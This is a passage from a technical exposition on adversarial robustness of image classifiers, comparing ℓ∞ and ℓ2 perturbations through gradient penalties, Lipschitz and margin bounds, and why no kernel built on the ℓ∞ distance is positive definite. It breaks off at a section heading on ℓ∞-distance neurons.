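A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists small ℓ∞ attacks but not an ℓ1 attack of size 2, and the reverse holds for a classifier that uses only the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have a lower average error over ℓ∞ attacks of size 2α/√d and ℓ1 attacks of size 2 than one that always guesses the same label. Their theorem does not cover ℓ2 together with ℓ∞. The ℓ2 sizes in the table stay at 2 and 4 as d grows, so requiring ℓ2 robustness does not increasingly favor either kind of feature. Tramèr and Boneh also note that real data is much more complicated than this distribution.

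### Larger images

Since √d grows with resolution, larger images might be harder to defend. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on a linear model grows in proportion to d when the average weight size stays fixed. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the average weight size usually shrinks as d grows. Networks normally start training from random weights, and a neuron with d inputs gets weights of typical size 1/√d to keep its output at a stable scale. The ℓ2 norm of those weights then does not depend on d, while their ℓ1 norm grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, the input gradients of deep ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional, scale in the same way, almost regardless of architecture.

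Their theorems do not cover trained networks, so they tested some experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size, keeping the structure and number of parameters about the same. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. As size increased, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew roughly as √d, and the networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at that point.

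A network could avoid this growth on the enlarged images by first averaging the copies of each original pixel. At 256 pixels per side, each pixel has 64 copies, so averaging would replace a gradient coordinate of size a with 64 coordinates of size a/64. This would leave the ℓ1 norm unchanged and divide the ℓ2 norm by 8. Ordinary training did not find this solution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms on the training images fell until they no longer depended on image size, while those on test images continued to grow. A penalty that measures gradients only at training examples may therefore fail to control them at test examples.

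Later papers extended the result for random weights from gradients to actual adversarial perturbations. Daniely and Schacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that for most random ReLU networks whose width decreases from layer to layer, most inputs x have an adversarial perturbation of Euclidean length about ‖x‖₂/√d, which gradient descent can find. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) removed the requirement of decreasing width for networks of constant depth by showing that such networks are nearly linear around an input.

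Copied pixels add no detail, so a test on real high-resolution images is more informative. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures, to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks with and without defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per coordinate at which a Euclidean attack succeeds on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on the generated pictures as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels.

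The number of coordinates rose 39-fold over the same range. If the Euclidean length of a successful attack had stayed constant, as the scaling at initialisation would suggest for scores of constant size, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. It fell less, so the Euclidean length rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. The networks therefore became more robust in ℓ2 distance but less robust per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks, and they did not measure ℓ∞ attacks, for which the trend could be weaker or stronger.

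### Training in one norm and testing in the other

If the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ were the same for every network on a given task, it would hardly matter which of the two norms a defence controlled. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found something close to this when they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with penalties on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, and with adversarial training in either norm. The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient norms lay almost on a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. After they rescaled the training strengths by the appropriate power of d, the two norms also gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. They concluded that protecting against one norm also protects against the others.

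Bietti and colleagues likewise saw little difference between ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, but in their experiments PGD training in the ℓ∞ norm did help against ℓ∞ attacks.

Newer measurements suggest that the ratio is not fixed. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, examined the input gradients of ResNets, a widely used type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. Larger ℓ∞ training budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more coordinates below a fixed threshold. Neither result settles the matter, since simply shrinking a gradient would produce both. But they also computed Hoyer sparsity, which is

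(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1).

The Hoyer sparsity of a gradient runs from 0 when all coordinates have equal size to 1 when only one is nonzero, and rescaling the gradient does not change it. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ training budget, whereas neither ℓ2 adversarial training nor weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) raised it. ℓ∞ training therefore lowered the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used smaller networks and a much weaker test attack, and perhaps the change in the ratio was too small to notice there.

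A first-order approximation gives a simple reason to expect this. Gong, Dou and Farnia note in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) that, for small ε, ℓ∞ adversarial training adds roughly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient to the objective, and ℓ1 penalties tend to produce zeros. Lunk and colleagues proved a more careful version for a close relative of the usual adversarial training procedure, applied to two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of unlimited data and neurons and a vanishing budget.

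Tests of how well robustness transfers support this, though few isolate the change from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* reports that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models defend well only against the kind of attack they trained on. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, beyond their usual ℓ∞ attack. Robust accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks, as one would expect from the example of the strong and weak features.

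Some of these losses may come from the size of the budget rather than the norm. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), the most accurate model at each test budget was nearly always the one trained at that budget. When a model trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 is tested at ℓ2 1.0, both the norm and the budget size change, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes.

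Training on several norms helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, it classified 18.2% of images correctly under all three, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier methods. Tramèr and Boneh found that training a model to resist several kinds of attack usually raised its error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with a model trained for each kind separately. Their results were worse on MNIST, where a network trained against gradient attacks in all three norms resisted ℓ∞ attacks, but its apparent robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 came largely from gradient masking. Attacks that did not use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. Testing with a gradient attack in a second norm can therefore make robustness seem to transfer when it doesn't.

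The choice of norm affects robust accuracies more than it affects comparisons between models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) measured how far small perturbations shift the predictions of neural networks that predict brain responses, and ranked the networks by the size of that shift. The ranking differed only slightly between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. However, the set included both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and the gap between those two groups is large enough to show up in either norm.

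## How are the Euclidean penalties rewritten for ℓ∞ perturbations?

Bietti and colleagues briefly give ℓ∞ versions of their penalties in Appendix D. They start from the duality between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms in the linear model. The Euclidean penalties measure the largest change in f over some set of perturbations, and the ℓ∞ versions keep that form but use the ℓ∞ norm to measure the perturbations.

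### The steepest slope in the ℓ∞ norm

The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of f is the largest value of (f(x) − f(z))/‖x − z‖∞ over all pairs of distinct inputs. Equation (17) of the appendix compares it with the gradient:

max over x, z of (f(x) − f(z))/‖x − z‖∞ ≥ max over x of ‖∇f(x)‖₁. (17)

The ℓ1 norm appears for the same reason as in the linear model. A small step t·sign(∇f(x)) raises the output by about t‖∇f(x)‖₁, so the slope approaches ‖∇f(x)‖₁ as t shrinks. The two sides of (17) are equal when the inputs fill a convex set, such as the cube of images with pixels between 0 and 1, because the whole line segment from z to x then lies in the set, and the average slope along it cannot exceed the steepest slope on it.

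The Lipschitz constant also has an adversarial form, the largest value of f(x + δ) − f(x) over all x and all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. This value is at most ε times the Lipschitz constant. The two are equal for a ReLU network without bias terms on the whole input space, by the same rescaling argument as in the Euclidean case.

The Euclidean quantities are lower bounds on the RKHS norm ‖f‖ because the feature map is non-expansive. A perturbation with ‖δ‖∞ = 1 can have Euclidean length √d, so the ℓ∞ quantities may exceed ‖f‖. Penalising them is still sensible, but the lower-bound argument no longer justifies it.

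### From the worst-case loss to an ℓ1 penalty

The appendix also gives an ℓ∞ version of robust optimisation. Write J(x) for the network's loss on an input x with its correct label. Equation (18) minimises the average worst-case loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(xᵢ + δ). (18)

This is ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, and one can search for each maximum with PGD. Bietti and colleagues also suggest a cheaper approximation for small ε. Near x, the loss is roughly linear, so J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x)·δ. The attacker's best choice is then δ = ε·sign(∇J(x)), as in the linear model, and

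max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ε‖∇J(x)‖₁.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this penalty for a general ℓp budget, using the corresponding dual norm of the gradient. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the error is of order ε² for a smooth loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that if training gives equal weight to the original and the perturbed example, the penalty is instead ε/2 times the ℓ1 norm.

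Suppose a network's output has gradient (3, −4) at an input with label +1 and margin 2. To first order, as for the linear score with these weights, the best ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by 5ε and the best ℓ∞ attack by 7ε. The logistic loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which has slope −0.119 at m = 2. The loss gradient therefore has ℓ1 norm 0.119 × 7 ≈ 0.83. If the network is exactly linear around this input, the penalty and the true effect of an ℓ∞ attack compare as follows:

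| Budget ε | Increase in loss according to the penalty | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0083 | 0.0086 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 1.574 |

At ε = 0.5 the attack flips the prediction, and the penalty captures only about a quarter of the increase in loss. All of this error comes from the curvature of the logistic loss. A real network is also curved, which adds to the error.

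Curvature matters more under an ℓ∞ constraint than under an ℓ2 constraint with the same ε. If the second derivative of J is at most C in every direction, the worst-case loss exceeds the linear estimate by at most C‖δ‖₂²/2. Since ‖δ‖₂ can reach ε√d, this bound is Cdε²/2, which is 1.5C for a 32×32 colour image with ε = 8/255. Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies the linear term by at most √d but the curvature bound by d, so the linear term may dominate only when ε is very small.

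Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, handle the error without assuming second derivatives. They define ω(ε) as the most by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate within the budget, over all inputs. They then use a loss that is negative exactly when the classification is correct, namely the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. An image is safe if

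J(x) + ε‖∇J(x)‖₁ + ω(ε) < 0.

Besides a small gradient, the image therefore needs a good margin and a loss that does not bend sharply nearby. ReLU networks can violate the last condition badly. For example, if the loss near x = 0 is constant up to x₁ = 0.01 and then rises with slope 10, the gradient at 0 is zero, but an attacker with ε = 0.03 can raise the loss by 0.2. In practice, Finlay and Oberman can only estimate ω(ε) from samples, so the inequality does not certify a real network.

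Finlay and Oberman also square the norm in their penalty, which corresponds to an attacker who may use any perturbation δ but has ‖δ‖∞²/(2c) subtracted from the gain. To first order, the best net gain is (c/2)‖∇J(x)‖₁². For ∇J(x) = (3, −4), that is 24.5c, compared with 12.5c when the subtracted term uses the ℓ2 norm. They prefer this attacker to one with a fixed budget because a hard limit ignores perturbations just beyond it. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* extends the idea by subtracting any convex function h(δ). The resulting penalty is the largest value of ∇J(x)·δ − h(δ), known as the Fenchel conjugate of h.

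### Penalising the output or the loss

Equation (17) uses the gradient of the network's output, while the penalty derived from (18) uses the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient is the output gradient times the slope of the loss, so the penalty shrinks on examples the network already classifies confidently, as in logistic regression. This can be useful because such examples may need no more protection, but it also means a network can reduce the penalty without becoming more robust.

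For the network with gradient (3, −4) and margin 2, multiplying the output by 10 raises the ℓ1 norm of the output gradient from 7 to 70 and lowers that of the loss gradient from 0.83 to about 0.0000001. If the network is linear near this input, an ℓ∞ attack still needs a budget of 2/7 ≈ 0.29 to reach the decision boundary. Dividing the output by 10 instead would lower the output penalty to 0.7, again with no gain in robustness, but the ordinary training loss counteracts this because it rises from 0.13 to 0.60 as the margin shrinks.

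Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalise outputs because a loss penalty can fade in this way. They sum the ℓ1 norms of the gradients of all the class outputs. They also apply the penalty at a perturbed copy of each training image, made with the fast gradient sign method, because they found that small gradients at the original images alone did not stop attacks.

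### What happens on each mini-batch

Appendix D does not spell out training steps, but those of the Euclidean penalties carry over. For a network with K classes and outputs f₁, …, f_K, one update with the gradient penalty from (17) works like this:

1. For each image x in the mini-batch and each class k, compute ∇f_k(x) and add up the absolute values of its coordinates.
2. For each class, keep only the image with the largest sum.
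3. Square the K sums that remain, add them together, and add a multiple of the result to the ordinary loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and update them.

The adversarial form replaces step 1 with a few ℓ∞ PGD steps for each image and class to search for the δ that most increases f_k(x + δ) − f_k(x). The update then holds the chosen image and perturbation fixed and differentiates only the change in output.

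Adversarial training runs the same kind of search on the loss and averages the results, so every image in the mini-batch contributes. The loss-gradient penalty also uses every image but needs no search.

| Training method | Searches for δ | Images that contribute | Differentiates through a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty, gradient form | No | One per class | Yes |
| Output penalty, adversarial form | Yes | One per class | No |
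| Adversarial training (18) | Yes | All | No |
| Loss-gradient penalty | No | All | Yes |

Bietti and colleagues list settings for ℓ∞ adversarial training and the ℓ1 loss-gradient penalty in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but not for an ℓ∞ version of either output penalty. They therefore seem not to have tested Equation (17), the proposal closest to their kernel argument.

Differentiating through a gradient takes more computation than an ordinary update. Backpropagation first computes ∇J(x), and then the backpropagation itself must be differentiated to find how each weight affects that gradient. This is called double backpropagation. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count 2 passes through the network for an ordinary update, 5 for one with the ℓ1 loss-gradient penalty and 8 for adversarial training with three PGD steps.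 Their measured times were close to these proportions, at 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch. By the same count, adversarial training with the five PGD steps that Bietti and colleagues use would take 12 passes.

Output penalties take more computation because each class needs its own gradient. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, notes that penalising all K outputs multiplies the computation for double backpropagation by K, and gives a method that saves up to a third of it for some such penalties. When Seck and colleagues combined their penalty with adversarial training, they saved time by penalising the gradient of the sum of the outputs. This is risky because the gradients can cancel. If two outputs have gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4), their ℓ1 norms add up to 14, but the gradient of their sum is zero.

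Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation altogether. They compute the sign of the loss gradient, treat it as a fixed direction, take a short step along it and penalise the squared slope

((J(x + hs) − J(x))/h)², where s = sign(∇J(x))/√d.

For small h this is ‖∇J(x)‖₁²/d, and the penalty's weight can absorb the factor 1/d. Training a CIFAR-10 network this way took about 5.2 hours, compared with 2.1 hours for ordinary training and 12.1 hours for seven-step adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The finite step also captures some of the curvature that an exact gradient misses. But with the paper's h = 0.01, it moves each value of a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.00018, less than a twentieth of a grey level, so it only captures curvature very close to the image.

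### Why the ℓ1 norm favours sparse gradients

Suppose a model must produce a certain change in score from two pixels, the first slightly more informative, so its weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), which ignores the second pixel. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm is about (0.55, 0.50), which uses both almost equally. An ℓ2 penalty barely shrinks a weight that is already small, whereas an ℓ1 penalty shrinks it as strongly as a large one.

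A linear model ignores a zero-weight pixel in every image, whereas a network's gradient changes with the input, so the network can rely on different pixels in different images. This fits Bietti and colleagues' preference for predictions that depend on a few salient regions of each image. They add that sparse gradients can make a model easier to interpret.

Lyu and colleagues took the opposite view and called the ℓ1 penalty "unnatural" because it does not treat all directions equally. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, −4) have the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ1 norms are 5 and 7. They worried that this unequal treatment could hurt performance, especially on data preprocessed to look Gaussian. The objection is weak for defence against ℓ∞ attacks, since the attacker's ℓ∞ budget also treats directions unequally and ℓ1 is its dual norm. The objection is stronger against preferring sparse gradients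 in general, because if preprocessing mixes the pixels together, a gradient with few nonzero coordinates may still depend on the whole image.

Some evidence suggests that penalised networks do focus on salient regions. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely the size of the loss gradient at each pixel follows the edges in the image. The average correlation, on logarithmic scales, was −0.44 for an ordinary network and +0.57 for one trained with the ℓ1 penalty. But it was also +0.57 for an adversarially trained network, whose gradients had more coordinates close to zero than those of the ℓ1-penalised network. The study did not include a network trained with an ℓ2 penalty, so the focus on edges may come from small gradients in general and not from the choice of ℓ1.

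### Corners that make training harder

The absolute value has a corner at zero, which lets an ℓ1 penalty produce exact zeros but also makes it awkward to minimise. If a gradient coordinate is 0.01 and each training step moves it by 0.03 towards zero, it jumps to −0.02, then back to 0.01, and never settles. Under a squared ℓ2 penalty, the push weakens as the coordinate shrinks, so it can settle smoothly. Solvers for linear models avoid this problem by setting small weights to exactly zero. Here, the coordinates of ∇J(x) depend on all the network's weights, so they cannot be set to zero directly.

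Bietti and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties behaved so similarly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, may handle the corners poorly, or both penalties may control the same kind of complexity on CIFAR-10. The second explanation fits the nearly proportional gradient norms that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured on that dataset.

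ReLU activations cause a separate problem for gradient penalties in any norm. For a fixed set of active units, the output of a ReLU network is linear in the input, and its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. A small change in the weights can therefore change the penalty abruptly. Etmann analysed these jumps and argued that averaging over a batch of examples makes them mostly harmless, but that does not seem to hold for strong penalties on large problems. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the ℓ1 penalty, it reached 17% accuracy on clean images with ReLU and 60% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training reached 59% with either activation, so the problem was the combination of ReLU and the penalty. Even smooth networks needed a low initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

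The sign step in ℓ∞ attacks has a similar corner, since a coordinate of the perturbation flips from −ε to ε when the corresponding gradient coordinate crosses zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) smooths the step by replacing the ℓ∞ budget with an ℓp budget for a large but finite p. For the gradient (0.001, −4), the sign step moves both coordinates equally far. With p = 10, the best first-order step moves the first coordinate only 40% as far as the second, and this ratio falls continuously to zero as the first gradient coordinate approaches zero.

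## Which guarantees are lost, and could another kernel restore them?

The Euclidean guarantee, |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖δ‖₂, follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and a non-expansive feature map. Only non-expansiveness involves the size of the perturbation, so only that property can fail under an ℓ∞ budget.

An ℓ∞ guarantee of the same form would need ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖∞. The linear kernel, for which Φ(x) = x, violates this: raising every coordinate by t moves the feature vector by t√d. For small t, so does the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, almost exactly. Since ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, what remains true is

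|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ √d · ‖f‖ · ‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ∞ penalties are therefore lower bounds on √d · ‖f‖, not on ‖f‖. No smaller factor works for every function, because with the linear kernel and w = (1/√d, …, 1/√d), the RKHS norm is 1 but the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, ‖w‖₁, is √d.

Dividing an ℓ∞ penalty by √d gives a lower bound on ‖f‖, but the bound isn't useful because ‖∇f(x)‖₁/√d is never larger than ‖∇f(x)‖₂, which the Euclidean gradient penalty already measures.

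### The margin that Proposition 1 now demands

An ℓ∞ budget changes only the first step in the proof of Proposition 1, where the limit on the change in f becomes ε√d‖f‖ instead of ε‖f‖. If err∞(f, ε) is the error rate under ℓ∞ attacks, then

err∞(f, ε) ≤ L(γ + 2ε√d‖f‖) + Õ(‖f‖B/(γ√n)).

For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, so a training example counts as a failure unless its margin is at least γ + 3.48‖f‖. For an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, the required margin would be γ + 0.063‖f‖.

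A Gaussian kernel machine with σ = 1 cannot meet this requirement on any example, because the required margin is γ + 3.48‖f‖ and its feature vectors have length 1, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖. Every training example therefore counts as a failure, and the bound on the error rate exceeds 100%. Replacing the linear estimate with the exact feature distance doesn't help much, because a perturbation of length 1.74 can still move the feature vector by 1.25. Increasing σ lowers the required margin to γ + 3.48‖f‖/σ, so σ must be above 3.48 before the bound can fall below 100%. But a larger σ also makes nearby images more alike in feature space, so separating them takes a larger ‖f‖.

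The linear kernel allows longer feature vectors and larger margins, but only if the classes are far apart. Suppose two training images x and z have opposite labels and both have margin 3.48‖f‖. Then f(x) and f(z) differ by 6.96‖f‖, which requires ‖x − z‖₂ ≥ 6.96. That is a root-mean-square difference of 32 grey levels over all 3072 coordinates, or 16 if fixing the norm limit in advance removes the factor of 2. However, a classifier that withstands the ℓ∞ attack on both images can exist even if only one coordinate differs by more than 16 grey levels.

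### A kernel built on the ℓ∞ distance

An obvious repair is to put the ℓ∞ distance into the Laplacian kernel:

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖∞/σ).

If this function had a feature map, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε would move the feature vector by at most √(2ε/σ), regardless of the number of pixels. With σ = 1 and ε = 8/255, f could change by at most 0.25‖f‖, compared with 1.28‖f‖ for the Euclidean Laplacian kernel on a colour image.

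But the function is not positive definite in three or more dimensions, so it has no feature map. Six points are enough to prove this:

- (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), each with weight 2;
- (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, −1), (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1), each with weight −1.

Two different points on the same line of this list are at ℓ∞ distance 2, and two points on different lines are at distance 1. Let q = exp(−1/σ), so that K is q at distance 1 and q² at distance 2. The sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all ordered pairs is then:

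| Pairs | Number | cᵢcⱼ | K | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weight-2 point with itself | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| A weight-(−1) point with itself | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two different weight-2 points | 2 | 4 | q² | 8q² |
| Two different weight-(−1) points | 12 | 1 | q² | 12q² |
| One point of each weight | 16 | −2 | q | −32q |

The total is 12 − 32q + 20q² = 4(1 − q)(3 − 5q), which is negative whenever q is between 0.6 and 1. At q = 0.8, for example, it is −0.8. For a positive definite kernel, this total would be the squared length of the weighted sum of the six feature vectors, so it could not be negative.

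The condition q > 0.6 means σ > 1.96, but rescaling the points covers every other σ. Multiplying all six by t changes q to exp(−t/σ), which approaches 1 as t shrinks. For example, q is 0.80 when σ = 1 and t = 0.22. At that scale, the points also fit within the range of valid pixel values if centred on mid-grey, so the kernel still fails when restricted to valid images. In more than three dimensions, the same points work with the extra coordinates set to a constant.

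Other formulas might still work. For exp(−(‖x − z‖∞/σ)^β), scaled-down copies of the same six points give a negative total whenever 2^β > 8/5, which means β is greater than about 0.68. This rules out the Gaussian form (β = 2) but not small exponents.

Isaac Schoenberg asked in 1938 which exponents β make such functions positive definite for a given norm. In three or more dimensions, the answers are:

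| Norm | Exponents that give a kernel |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0 < β ≤ 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0 < β ≤ 2 |
| ℓq with 2 < q < ∞ | none |
| ℓ∞ | none |

Schoenberg solved the ℓ1 and ℓ2 cases, which cover the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels. Koldobsky proved the result for finite q above 2 in *Schoenberg's Problem on Positive Definite Functions*. For ℓ∞, Koldobsky credits Misiewicz with a stronger theorem from 1989 that in three or more dimensions, the only positive definite functions of ‖x − z‖∞ alone are constants, which as kernels treat all images as identical. According to *Second derivative test for isometric embeddings in Lₚ*, Zastavny proved a similarly strong result for finite q.

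The two-dimensional case is an exception, and *The Fourier transform of order statistics with applications to Lorentz spaces* gives its exponents as β ≤ 1. The case β = 1 follows from the identity max(|a|, |b|) = (|a + b| + |a − b|)/2. This identity makes the ℓ∞ kernel a product of two one-dimensional Laplacian kernels, and a product of kernels is a kernel.

*New criteria on positive-definite distributions* (Haddad, 2025) shows that some functions of any norm, including ℓ∞, are positive definite in a weaker sense that applies to averages instead of individual points. In three or more dimensions, these functions grow without limit as x approaches z, so K(x, x) would be infinite and no input could have a feature vector of finite length.

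### Why no kernel avoids the factor √d

Misiewicz's theorem excludes only kernels that depend solely on the ℓ∞ distance. Other kernels with feature maps that are non-expansive in ℓ∞ are easy to find. One is the Gaussian kernel with σ = √d, which is about 55 for a 32×32 colour image. With this kernel, a perturbation δ moves the feature vector by at most ‖δ‖₂/√d ≤ ‖δ‖∞. However, with any kernel, some functions have much larger RKHS norms than others that are equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

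To see why, take a feature map that is differentiable at x, so that a small step δ moves the feature vector by about Tδ for some linear map T. Let eᵢ be a unit step in coordinate i. Now choose random signs s₁, …, s_d and expand the squared length of T(s₁, …, s_d) = s₁Te₁ + … + s_dTe_d. The cross terms cancel on average, which leaves

average of ‖T(s₁, …, s_d)‖² = ‖Te₁‖² + … + ‖Te_d‖².

Every vector of signs has ℓ∞ norm 1, so if the feature map is non-expansive in ℓ∞, the left-hand side is at most 1. At least one coordinate i must then have ‖Teᵢ‖ ≤ 1/√d. If f has slope 1 in that coordinate at x, as f(x) = xᵢ does, then 1 = ⟨f, Teᵢ⟩ ≤ ‖f‖/√d. The norm ‖f‖ is therefore at least √d, even though the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of xᵢ is 1.

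Another kernel can therefore change which functions the factor √d affects, but it cannot remove the factor. The linear kernel x·z gives the correct ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant for a function of a single pixel, but underestimates it by a factor of √d for a function that uses all pixels equally. The rescaled kernel x·z/d gives the correct constant for the second function, but overestimates it by a factor of √d for the first.

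Geometers express this as distortion, the ratio between the most and the least that a map stretches distances. Any map from d-dimensional ℓ∞ space into a Hilbert space has distortion at least √d. This bound holds even for maps that are not smooth everywhere, because a map with finite distortion is differentiable at almost every point. A distance ρ embeds in a Hilbert space without distortion if and only if exp(−tρ²) is positive definite for every t > 0 (*A probabilistic proof of Schoenberg's theorem*, 2018). The six points show that ℓ∞ does not meet this condition.

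A kernel that ignores all but k coordinates replaces √d with √k, which helps if one knows in advance which pixels matter.

Randomised smoothing has a similar limit. This defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that the method cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees for budgets much larger than 1/√d.

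### Linear models with a small ℓ1 norm

For linear models, one can avoid the factor by replacing the RKHS norm with ‖w‖₁. Bietti and colleagues note in Appendix D that their margin bound then adapts to ℓ∞ perturbations if one also uses Kakade and colleagues' 2009 complexity bound for such models.

Two steps of the proof change. An ℓ∞ perturbation changes the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, which replaces ε‖f‖. The other change is in the Rademacher complexity, now that of the models with ‖w‖₁ ≤ λ. By duality, it equals λ times the expected ℓ∞ norm of the average training image after each image receives a random sign. Each coordinate of that average is typically no larger than 1/√n when pixels lie between 0 and 1. The largest of the d coordinates is only somewhat larger, at most √(2 log(2d)/n) in expectation. The result is

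err∞(w, ε) ≤ L(γ + 2ε‖w‖₁) + Õ(‖w‖₁√(log d)/(γ√n)).

The factor √(2 log(2d)) is 4.2 for a 32×32 colour image and 4.5 for a 64×64 one, whereas √d doubles from 55 to 111.

The required margin is never larger than the one from the √d conversion, because ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖w‖₂, but the complexity term improves only for sparse models. If pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, B in the Euclidean bound is about 28. The ℓ1 version is then smaller if ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is below 28/4.2, or about 6.6, which means fewer than about 44 nonzero weights if they are all equal. Bietti and colleagues leave similar bounds for neural networks to future research.

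### Replacing the Hilbert space

The same idea extends to nonlinear models. A reproducing kernel Banach space keeps the formula f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩ but uses one norm for feature vectors and the dual norm for functions, instead of a single Hilbert space norm for both. Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to pairs of dual norms, then bounds the change in f(x) by the dual norm of f times the distance in feature space.

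For example, fix N centres c₁, …, c_N and use the features φⱼ(x) = exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖∞/σ), the same similarity function that failed as a kernel. The model is f(x) = α₁φ₁(x) + … + α_Nφ_N(x). By the triangle inequality, a perturbation changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖∞ and hence each feature by at most ‖δ‖∞/σ. Measuring the features in ℓ∞ and the weights in ℓ1 gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖α‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞/σ.

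No factor of √d appears, and the similarity function does not have to be positive definite. Training with the usual losses and an ℓ1 penalty on α is still a convex problem, but unlike kernel ridge regression, it does not reduce to a single linear system. If one picks the centres independently of the training sample, the margin bound for linear models also applies, with log N in place of log d. The bound on f is often pessimistic because it assumes that every feature can change at its full rate in the most harmful direction at once.

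*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses the same pairing of norms in a deep network to build test cases with known answers for programs that try to prove networks robust. The features come from D convolutional blocks, each of which multiplies ℓ∞ distances by at most λ < 1. The correct class leads by Γ at the original image, and the lead varies with the features through weights w. Without a preprocessing step, the prediction is safe when Γ > ‖w‖₁λᴰε. With ‖w‖₁ = 10, ten blocks and λ = 0.9, a lead of 0.11 is enough at ε = 8/255.

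### Networks of ℓ∞-distance neurons

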